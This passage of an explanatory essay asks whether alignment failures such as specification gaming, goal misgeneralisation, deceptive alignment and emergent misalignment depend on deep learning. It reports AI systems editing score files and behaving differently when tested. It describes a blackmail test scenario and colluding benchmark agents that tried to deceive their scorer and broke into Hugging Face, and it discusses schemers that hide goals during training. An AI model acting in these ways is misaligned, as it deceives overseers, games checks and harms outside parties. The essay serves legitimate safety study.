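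In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. To answer, the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs, and the lens shows "spider" at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the model answered 6 instead of 8. In 50 tests of this kind, swapping the unstated intermediate concept changed the answer to fit the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

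These swaps partly answer Wentworth's worry about labels. The name "spider" comes from what the pattern does rather than from an engineer's decision, and in most trials the model behaved as the name suggests. A broader test gave weaker results. The researchers took 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, such as what a country's capital is or what language its people speak, and swapped one item for another. The answer changed correctly in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

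Gurnee and colleagues also report that the lens misses a lot. Typically only about 25 of its word patterns are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. The lens can read little in the first third of the layers. The basic method also finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, so it misses many important ones. When the researchers recorded the model's whole internal pattern for a concept, about 93% of it lay outside what the lens can read.

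That last figure understates the lens's power, because the readable part has an unusually large effect. When the researchers swapped only the readable part of a concept, the new concept rose to the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. When they deleted the most active word patterns throughout the middle layers, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on questions that required an unspoken step fell almost to zero.

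So a good deal of the model's multi-step reasoning passes through a small part that people can partly read, while well-practised skills mostly bypass it. In one test, the model was given a passage with lines of about 46 characters. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, but it answered 65 after the researchers altered the count in the readable part. When it continued the passage, however, it broke its lines in the same places whether or not they had altered the count, so it was using the line length in a form that the lens didn't show.

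Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes what the lens found in safety tests. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. In a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests where the output looked harmless.

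Anthropic calls the lens an imperfect tool, and the company was studying its own models. It has released the code. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model but doesn't test the findings about safety.

The technique itself depends on deep learning. The researchers could calculate slopes, swap one pattern and run the model again only because a neural network consists of smooth arithmetic that anyone with the weights can repeat. A learned system whose parts changed in jumps might be just as opaque but impossible to study this way, so in this respect a different method could make the problem worse.

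For now, people can read some of what a language model works out but much less of what it does automatically. Recalling the colour of a tyre takes the model one step, and the researchers group it with the automatic skills. A plan to deceive someone would probably take several steps and leave words that people could find with the lens, at least while the plan was new to the model. If training had rewarded the same deception thousands of times, it might become as automatic as breaking a line in the right place.

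## The same failures in systems that are not neural networks

If a failure also occurs without deep learning, deep learning can't be its only cause. Researchers have recorded two such failures both in neural networks and in other systems. One is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers didn't want. When the objective is a reward, people also call this reward hacking. The other is fragility, in which an attacker can make the system give a wrong answer by slightly changing its input. Some well-known examples of specification gaming came from systems that contained a neural network, so each case is worth checking.

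### Programs bred to pass tests

Many of the best examples come from digital evolution, a technique that imitates animal breeding. A computer copies candidate solutions with random changes, scores each one automatically, and makes more copies of those that score well. It doesn't calculate slopes, and the candidates can be anything a computer can copy, such as a program or the design of a lens. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them.

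GenProg uses evolutionary search to repair faulty software. Its users write tests, and a candidate repair scores one point for each test it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the experimenters kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. When experimenters limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. The candidates were ordinary code, and the account mentions no neural network.

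Charles Ofria wanted to study how small, competing programs that copy themselves adapt to frequent mutations when they can't gain by copying faster. His system paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received those inputs.

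He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each family of programs in the normal environment and deleting any that would have outpaced their ancestors.

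Some people fear that a capable AI would behave well only during tests. Ofria's programs did something similar, though they had no neural network and could not plan. The test removed programs that copied themselves quickly during it, so the only fast copiers that survived were those that did not copy quickly while being tested.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft or pilot, which earned a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues mention no neural network in this case either.

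Other experiments in the collection did evolve neural networks, by mutation and selection instead of gradient descent. In one, networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the experimenters always presented the two in alternation. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed whatever had happened last time. In a student competition, another network played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. It won many games by playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

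### Eurisko

Lenat's earlier program, Eurisko, is the best-known symbolic example. *EURISKO* (1983) describes a system that stored its knowledge, including its rules of thumb for finding new ideas, as labelled records. The program could also write new rules. Each record had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been.

One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, H59, reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team at first couldn't understand why it was so good. After monitoring it, they found that whenever Eurisko produced a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard the team might add. The team eventually put a small part of the code where no rule could change it.

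Eurisko contained explicit rules and no neural network, yet one of its rules, H59, inflated its own score by altering the records the score was based on. Because the rules were readable, the team could establish exactly what H59 did, but only after watching it run.

Lenat also had Eurisko design fleets for a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on ships. Most players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982. Some of its success came from oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit did not affect how well they fought.

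Lenat wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare, so he didn't count this as a failure. If a navy had asked for a design and received the same one, it would have been specification gaming. Whether an exploit counts as a failure depends on what people wanted, which may not appear anywhere in the program.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Reward Shaping* (FF, 2021), a page of personal notes, describes a failure in a bicycle experiment of this kind. To speed up learning, the designers rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal, but they didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent could therefore earn more reward by riding in circles than by reaching the goal.

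Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 20 metres across earns about 20 points on the half of each lap that approaches the goal and loses none on the other half. After 50 laps the agent has earned about 1,000 points, and it can keep going. If the agent also lost one point for every metre it moved away, each lap would earn nothing.

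Randløv and Alstrøm's agent used two neural networks, one for balance and one for steering, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. A table that listed an action for every position would also send the bicycle in circles if those actions maximised the long-run total of the faulty reward.

### How often a search finds a loophole

All these systems searched for something that scored well, and the score only roughly matched what people wanted. Cyc and payroll software can also give wrong answers, but they don't usually try thousands of alternatives to raise a score, so they have less opportunity to find a loophole. This kind of failure comes from optimisation, which many methods besides neural networks also use.

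The method can still affect how often the failure occurs. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than solving the problem. Suppose that one random change in 10,000 makes a sorting program return an empty list, and one in a million repairs it properly. If the search stops at the first candidate that passes every test, the chance that it has found the loophole is

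0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose that a language model trained on human code proposes a correct repair in 20% of its attempts and the empty list in 0.1%. The chance that a passing attempt is the empty list falls to about 0.5%, although the test is just as faulty. These figures are invented, but they show how pretraining on human text could make specification gaming rarer. Further training on the test score could raise the chance again by rewarding the empty list whenever the model produces it.

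Better tests also help, whatever the method. GenProg's users eventually got properly repaired programs by correcting the score or forbidding certain behaviour. They could do this because the failures were obvious and did little harm.

### Small changes that fool many kinds of model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer, usually without misleading a person. Deep networks are notoriously vulnerable to such inputs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested whether other kinds of model are vulnerable too, and whether an input made to fool one kind also fools another.

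They trained five kinds of model to recognise handwritten digits. One was a deep network. The second, logistic regression, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. The third, a support vector machine, draws the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest gap. The fourth, a decision tree, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the pixels. The fifth, a nearest-neighbour model, finds the most similar stored images and gives the new image their label.

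Logistic regression has no layers, but it can still be fragile. Suppose a model distinguishes 3s from 8s by adding up 784 weighted pixels, and a positive total means 3. Every weight has a size of 0.1, and one image has a total of +3. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.05, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.005, but together the 784 changes lower it by 3.92, to −0.92, so the model classifies the image as an 8.

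Papernot and colleagues made altered images against one model and gave them to the others. Their results include these:

| Model that the attackers used to make the images | Model that received them | Share it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Support vector machine | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Majority vote of all five models | 44.14% |
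| Range across the kinds tested | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Range across the kinds tested | Deep network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

The deep network resisted these attacks best. The decision tree, which people often recommend because it is readable, did worst, so replacing the network with a tree would have made this problem worse. Deep networks did less well when the attackers used another deep network trained on different images. At least 49% of the altered images then succeeded, compared with more than 94% between two logistic regression models and generally lower rates between two models of the other kinds.

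The rates are not perfectly comparable because the attack on the decision tree made much smaller changes than the others, averaging 1.05% against 11.5% on the same measure of total change. We would therefore expect images made against the tree to fool other models less often. Classifying the digits was also an easy task that all five methods could do reasonably well. But Papernot and colleagues attacked commercial systems too. They sent 800 queries each to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained their own logistic regression model to imitate the answers, and altered images to fool the imitation. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of these images wrong, and Google's got 88.94% wrong.

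Nobody is sure why the same images fool such different models. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that Ilyas and others suggested the weakness comes from the data. In their account, the training images contain faint patterns that predict the right answer but people don't use, and any method that learns those patterns will make mistakes when an attacker changes them. If this is right, a different learning method would help only if it ignored the patterns. The explanation can't cover everything, because *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that attacks do not always transfer from one model to another. Attackers also find it much easier to make a second model give some wrong answer than a particular one.

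These attacks are relevant to Garrabrant's worry about a planner that exploits its checker's weaknesses, because such a planner is in much the same position as the attacker. The results for digits suggest that building the checker as a decision tree wouldn't prevent this by itself, though they leave open whether anyone can prove a particular tree model safe. They aren't evidence about a checker made of hand-written rules, because all five models learned from examples.

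### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

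Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw, and an automatic scorer judged its success. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret data without using the flaws.

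In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check. For days, agents worked together on ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with the scoring, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

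In both the GenProg and OpenAI cases, the developers measured something other than what they wanted, and there was a way to score well without doing the task. But GenProg had no representation of its tests. It made random changes, and the candidate that deleted the answer files happened to score well. The OpenAI agents worked from a theory about a scorer they had not seen, and part of the theory was false. Having a theory allowed them to pursue a loophole that needed many steps, few of which raised the score by themselves. Random changes would be very unlikely to find a loophole like that.

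The agents also joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. When GenProg deleted its answer files, the experimenters could restore them and write a better test, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and fixing the benchmark could not undo that.

The mismatch between score and intention is the same as in the old cases, but the system's reach has changed, and the agents could also reason about the mismatch, plan around it and cooperate. None of these abilities is by definition limited to neural networks, so a symbolic system with them might well cause the same kind of incident.

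OpenAI's agents may have learned to pursue the score during training, though. GenProg selected candidates for their scores in the same run in which it found the loopholes. OpenAI's agents were being tested, not trained, so they presumably already tended to seek high scores. METR didn't investigate where this tendency came from, and earlier incidents during training were outside its remit. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. If it can, training by gradient descent may have contributed to this incident in a way that can't be seen in the older cases.

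METR's account also has gaps. Its researchers had too many long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also lacked a small part of the studied agents' communications. These problems make the exact counts less certain but are unlikely to overturn the finding that hundreds of agents took part.

### The missing comparison

The old cases prove that specification gaming can occur without a neural network, but we can't estimate from them how often it does. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution produced what the researchers wanted. The 90 submissions could have come from 1,000 experiments, which would make surprises fairly common, or from 100,000, which would make them rare.

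Eurisko's record is selective for another reason. Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the 1981 victory. We know about H59 because its score was high enough to attract attention, and a rule that assigned itself less credit might have escaped notice.

The larger difficulty is that the non-neural systems were all weak, and differences in ability can't be separated from differences in method:

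| | Weak or narrow system | Highly capable general system |
|---|---|---|
| No neural network | GenProg, Ofria's programs and Eurisko exploited their scoring | None exists |
| Neural network | The evolved five-in-a-row player exploited its opponents' software | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |

The left-hand column suggests that weak systems exploit faulty scoring with or without a neural network, and the bottom row suggests that greater ability makes the consequences worse. To learn whether method matters among highly capable systems, we would need evidence for the empty cell, which is for highly capable systems that are not neural networks. A reasonable first guess is that they would exploit faulty scoring too, because a faulty score is faulty for every system that tries to maximise it. But a capable symbolic system might be constrained by written prohibitions that its search can't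 remove, like the protected code in Eurisko, or it might find loopholes in those too.

For a smaller comparison, researchers could now give GenProg and a language model the same simple repair jobs that both can do, with the same faulty tests, and count how often each exploits the tests. Papernot and colleagues could compare five methods this way because all five could read digits. Comparing GenProg with a language model would show how much the method matters for small programs, but it couldn't cover anything like the attack on Hugging Face, which GenProg has no means of attempting.

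## Whether training by gradient descent adds unintended goals

GenProg and OpenAI's agents exploited faulty scores. Even if developers removed every fault, so that a system could score well in training only by doing exactly what they wanted, the system might still learn to pursue a different goal that happened to go along with a high score throughout training. Nobody would notice until pursuing that goal led the system to do something the developers didn't want.

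*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms outer alignment, for making the stated objective match what people want, and inner alignment, for making the trained system pursue the stated objective. In the paper's example, an agent gets one point for reaching a door in a maze, which is all its designers want it to do. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, both agents find their way equally well, but the door-seeking agent goes to a door and the red-seeking agent goes to a red object. The red-seeking agent shows goal misgeneralisation, because its skills carry over to the new maze but the intended goal doesn't.

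### Why the problem needs a learned model

A hand-written planner pursues the objective its programmer wrote into it, even if that objective is unwise. A system's goal can differ from the stated objective only when some procedure selects the system for its results and nobody writes the goal into the system itself.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about trained systems that plan. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in without searching, and they think networks that classify images generally don't search either. But training is itself a search, and it could produce a network that also searches, which they call a mesa-optimiser. Developers don't directly choose a mesa-optimiser's objective, only the objective they use to train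 it.

A simple calculation suggests why training might produce one. Suppose an agent will face N situations, each of which needs a different policy. Training can spend its effort on habits, which it must divide among the N situations, or on a general ability to search, which helps in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still in the running. The effort that goes into each situation is

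(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

where P is the total training effort, x is the effort the network supplies by searching, and f(x) is what training must spend to build that ability. Say that P is 100 bits, and that a search worth 5 bits costs 50 to build. With one situation, habits alone give 100 and the network that searches gets 50 + 5 = 55. With 100 situations, habits alone give 1 and the network that searches gets 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. Varied work therefore favours planners. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this toy model makes many questionable assumptions, and they were certain that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers.

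Nothing in the formula refers to neural networks. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never become a planner, but a procedure that looked for the shortest program to solve a task might well find a program that plans. Hubinger and colleagues put genetic algorithms, which breed solutions much as GenProg does, in the same class as gradient descent, because both improve a candidate by small steps. So the problem requires a flexible learner and a process that selects by results, and a neural network is only one way to get these. The learner doesn't have to search internally, either, since a network with only habits could also head for red things.

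Developers could write the search by hand and train only the part that predicts the objective, much as the best Go programs of 2019 combined hand-written search with trained evaluation. People would then know where in the system to look for the goal. But if the predictor were trained only on red doors, the training would still not settle whether a blue door counts.

### The comparison with evolution

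Natural selection is the best-known search that has produced planners with goals of their own. It favoured whatever spread genes, yet people want good food and friendship, and many decide not to have children. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains this with squirrels. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to have offspring would need to understand winter, eating and mating. A simple urge to hide nuts also worked and was much easier to evolve. The page argues that gradient descent likewise reinforces whatever improves behaviour soonest, and suggests that chatbots have acquired an urge to flatter users in this way. It expects similar trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology.

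Hubinger and colleagues also use the comparison with evolution, but they don't expect it to "live up to intense scrutiny". Evolution changes genes, which set up the brain's machinery for learning and reward, and each person then acquires most of their particular wants during life. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, and any wants the network has would be in those weights. Early humans also had no concept of a gene, so they couldn't have wanted to spread theirs, whereas a language model has read a great deal about helpfulness before anyone rewards it for being helpful. The standard example is ice cream, which people crave although it didn't exist when their tastes evolved. This example is weaker than it looks, because people who love ice cream learned to want it by eating it and finding it rewarding.

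These differences make evolution a poor guide to how often gradient descent goes wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that their case contains no theory that data could refute. But the agent that seeks red things goes wrong among blue doors without learning anything new, so the objection about ice cream doesn't refute the narrower worry. And since evolution isn't gradient descent, it can be an example of this problem only if the problem comes from selecting for results in general.

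### Counting the goals that fit

The maze shows that an unintended goal is possible. A common argument tries to show that one is likely:

1. Training selects a system for its behaviour in the training situations.
2. Many different goals would lead to equally good behaviour there.
3. Developers would be content with only a few of those goals.
4. Training is no more likely to produce one of these goals than another.

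If 1,000 goals fit the training data equally well, ten of them are acceptable, and training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of getting an unacceptable goal is 99%. Hubinger and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to conclude that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will have an objective that matches the stated one only on the training data.

The first premise matters even when the training data contain the right answer. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends on the lamp. An agent with the goal of pressing the button behaves exactly like one with the goal of turning on the lamp. The timing gives a clue, because the reward arrives with the light, not the press. But a procedure that only compares how well the two agents behave can't use that clue.

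The second premise applies to far more goals if the system can plan well ahead and knows that it is in training. Such a system may have a reason to behave well until training ends, whatever its long-term goals are. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls such systems schemers.

The first three premises could be true of any method that learns from behaviour. The fourth is about inductive bias, which differs between methods, so any danger specific to gradient descent would have to come from its inductive bias.

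### What gradient descent prefers

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the fourth premise. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on 992 problems. A function can give any answers to the other pairs and still fit those 992. If every function that fits were equally likely, the network would have a one in 19,999 chance of getting a new problem right, and about a one in 10^43 chance of getting ten right. By this reasoning, the network should have learned nothing beyond its examples, but it did well on new problems.

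Networks can represent the bad functions too. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although bad solutions lay close to the path it took. Gradient descent evidently favors some of the functions that fit the training data over others.

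"Evenly" also has no definite meaning until someone decides what to count. A post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random straight line joining two points on the circle. Three procedures for choosing the line all treat the possibilities evenly, but they give different chances that it is longer than a side of the triangle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a radius and then a random point on it for the line to cross at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

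A commenter on that post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals on almost any way of counting. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but it isn't hard for selection to produce legs. He thinks nobody knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill us.

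Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that a trained network has a goal apart from its patterns of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the odds that each plan will lead to a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest odds. They expect that if the system could search an enormous number of plans, it would choose one that fools the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling surgery, even though we could describe it as wanting to avoid lawsuits. They put the chance that scheming will emerge by itself in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less.

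### Simple is not the same as intended

Commenters replied to Belrose and Pope that it is better to count the settings of a network's weights, and that this count avoids their objection. Training adjusts weights, and a simple function leaves many of them free to take any value. Suppose that ten on-off switches determine what a network does. A rule that depends on three of them leaves seven free, so 2^7 = 128 settings produce it. A rule that depends on eight leaves two free, so only four settings produce it. Counting each setting equally favours the simple rule by 32 to 1, which would explain why networks learn to add.

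But this bias favours the intended goal only if that goal is simple. "Go to something red" may well be simpler for a network than "go to a door". Hubinger and colleagues expected that several of the unintended goals would usually be simpler than the intended one, because there are more of them.

Carlsmith complains that people who argue from simplicity often don't make clear what they mean by it or how gradient descent selects for it. If simple means short to write down, simplicity might favour scheming, because the instructions for a schemer can leave its final goal open. If it means quick to compute, honesty has an advantage, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle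 signs that it could escape. One commenter accepted that the extra computation counts against scheming, but thought it might matter very little. He argued that anyone who assumes a highly capable AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive.

Belrose and Pope are right that premise 4 fails, and without that premise the argument can't support a figure like 99%. Their evidence doesn't support 0.1% either. The new addition problems were of the same kind as the old ones, and an agent that seeks red things would also pass a test on new mazes with red doors. Better evidence for their view comes from language models, which can follow instructions in other languages even when the examples that taught them to follow instructions were in English. The training data didn't determine how the models would respond to other languages, and they did what people wanted.

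A learner without some preference for simple patterns could not generalize beyond its examples, so it could hardly become highly capable. Any successful replacement for gradient descent would presumably also have such a preference, and we would again have to ask whether the simplest goal that fits the examples is the intended one. An unintended goal could be more or less likely than with gradient descent, because what counts as simple depends on the method.

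### Agents that learned the wrong goal in games

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on simple video games with computer-generated levels. They rewarded the networks for the intended task, but in the training levels a network could also earn the reward by pursuing a different goal. They then changed the levels.

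| Task | In training | In the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin (CoinRun) | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin |
| Reach some cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | Yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
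| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

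The coin result depended heavily on the training data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents did much better at seeking it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels, so the fact that such a small change fixed the problem supports Belrose and Pope. The maze result was harder to change, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

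The yellow gem result is more informative about the method, because the training levels favoured neither colour nor shape. Something about the network, its training or the way the game presented the objects led the agent to choose colour. Another kind of learner might have chosen shape, and neither choice is wrong unless someone has specified which they wanted.

A different learning algorithm also helped an agent get the coin. The 2023 experiment tested an agent called ACE, which kept learning in the changed levels without reward. ACE went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. So learning from reward didn't make the failure inevitable, though ACE also had the advantage of seeing the new levels.

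Saying that the standard agent had a wrong goal may credit it with too much. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents that used their own internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. Running right had always been enough during training, so the agent had never needed to notice coins. A language model has concepts of coins and honesty before its reward training begins, so missing concepts should matter less for the systems of 2026. The CoinRun experiments do not test for scheming, however, because those agents, unlike the 2026 systems, could not plan or understand that they were in training.

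### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a different failure in language models, called emergent misalignment. After further training on computer code with security flaws, the models gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that this happened in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Both versions used gradient descent and the same code, so the difference must have come from the context in the training data.

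There are two main explanations for why training a model on bad code also changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks. One is that the model treats the bad code as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating, and then imitates that author everywhere. The other is that gradient descent changes whatever weights help with writing bad code, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. The first explanation depends on what the model learned from human text, and the second on the training method.

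*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests both explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. The experimenters found a group of patterns in the model's internal numbers that were connected with its persona and existed before the harmful training. When they removed only these patterns from the numbers passing between layers throughout that training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to a model that had never received the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing them from the changes that gradient descent made to the weights left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6%. These results fit the first explanation better, at least for this model.

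In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach the narrow task equally well without the broad harm. They varied the learning schedule, but found no strong case of a better-aligned model that fitted the training data as closely. Before the narrow training, the model's internal numbers when it had read a test question but not yet answered it could predict how aligned its answer would be after the training, which suggests that the starting model matters a good deal. Because every run used gradient descent, the experiment can't show whether another method would avoid the harm.

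The effect also occurs in larger models and after very small changes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. Adding an honesty pattern taken from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% with one technique and 20.8% with another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause the effect. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which holds 16.8 million weights, such an adapter has only 8,192 adjustable numbers.

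These percentages aren't comparable across experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers also still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

The models in these experiments learned from written examples, so emergent misalignment doesn't require learning from reward. But it can also start with reward. In November 2025 Anthropic reported misalignment that arose from reward hacking in production training. The faulty score taught the model to exploit the score and also led it to become misaligned in other ways, so a failure of outer alignment can cause a failure of inner alignment. If the explanation from imitation is right, a symbolic system that had only rules about code would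 be immune, because it would contain no information about the kind of person who writes bad code. A system that had learned as much about people as a language model has might be vulnerable, whatever method it learned by.

### Training as a remedy

Further training can also weaken unwanted tendencies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents worked on small open models of up to 7 billion weights, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor per attempt. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

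Three to five tests measured each failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new training closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root of the product. A method that closed 0.8 of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.53, but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the tests.

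For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to almost all of the simulated conversations in which an auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, which covered seven of the failures. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

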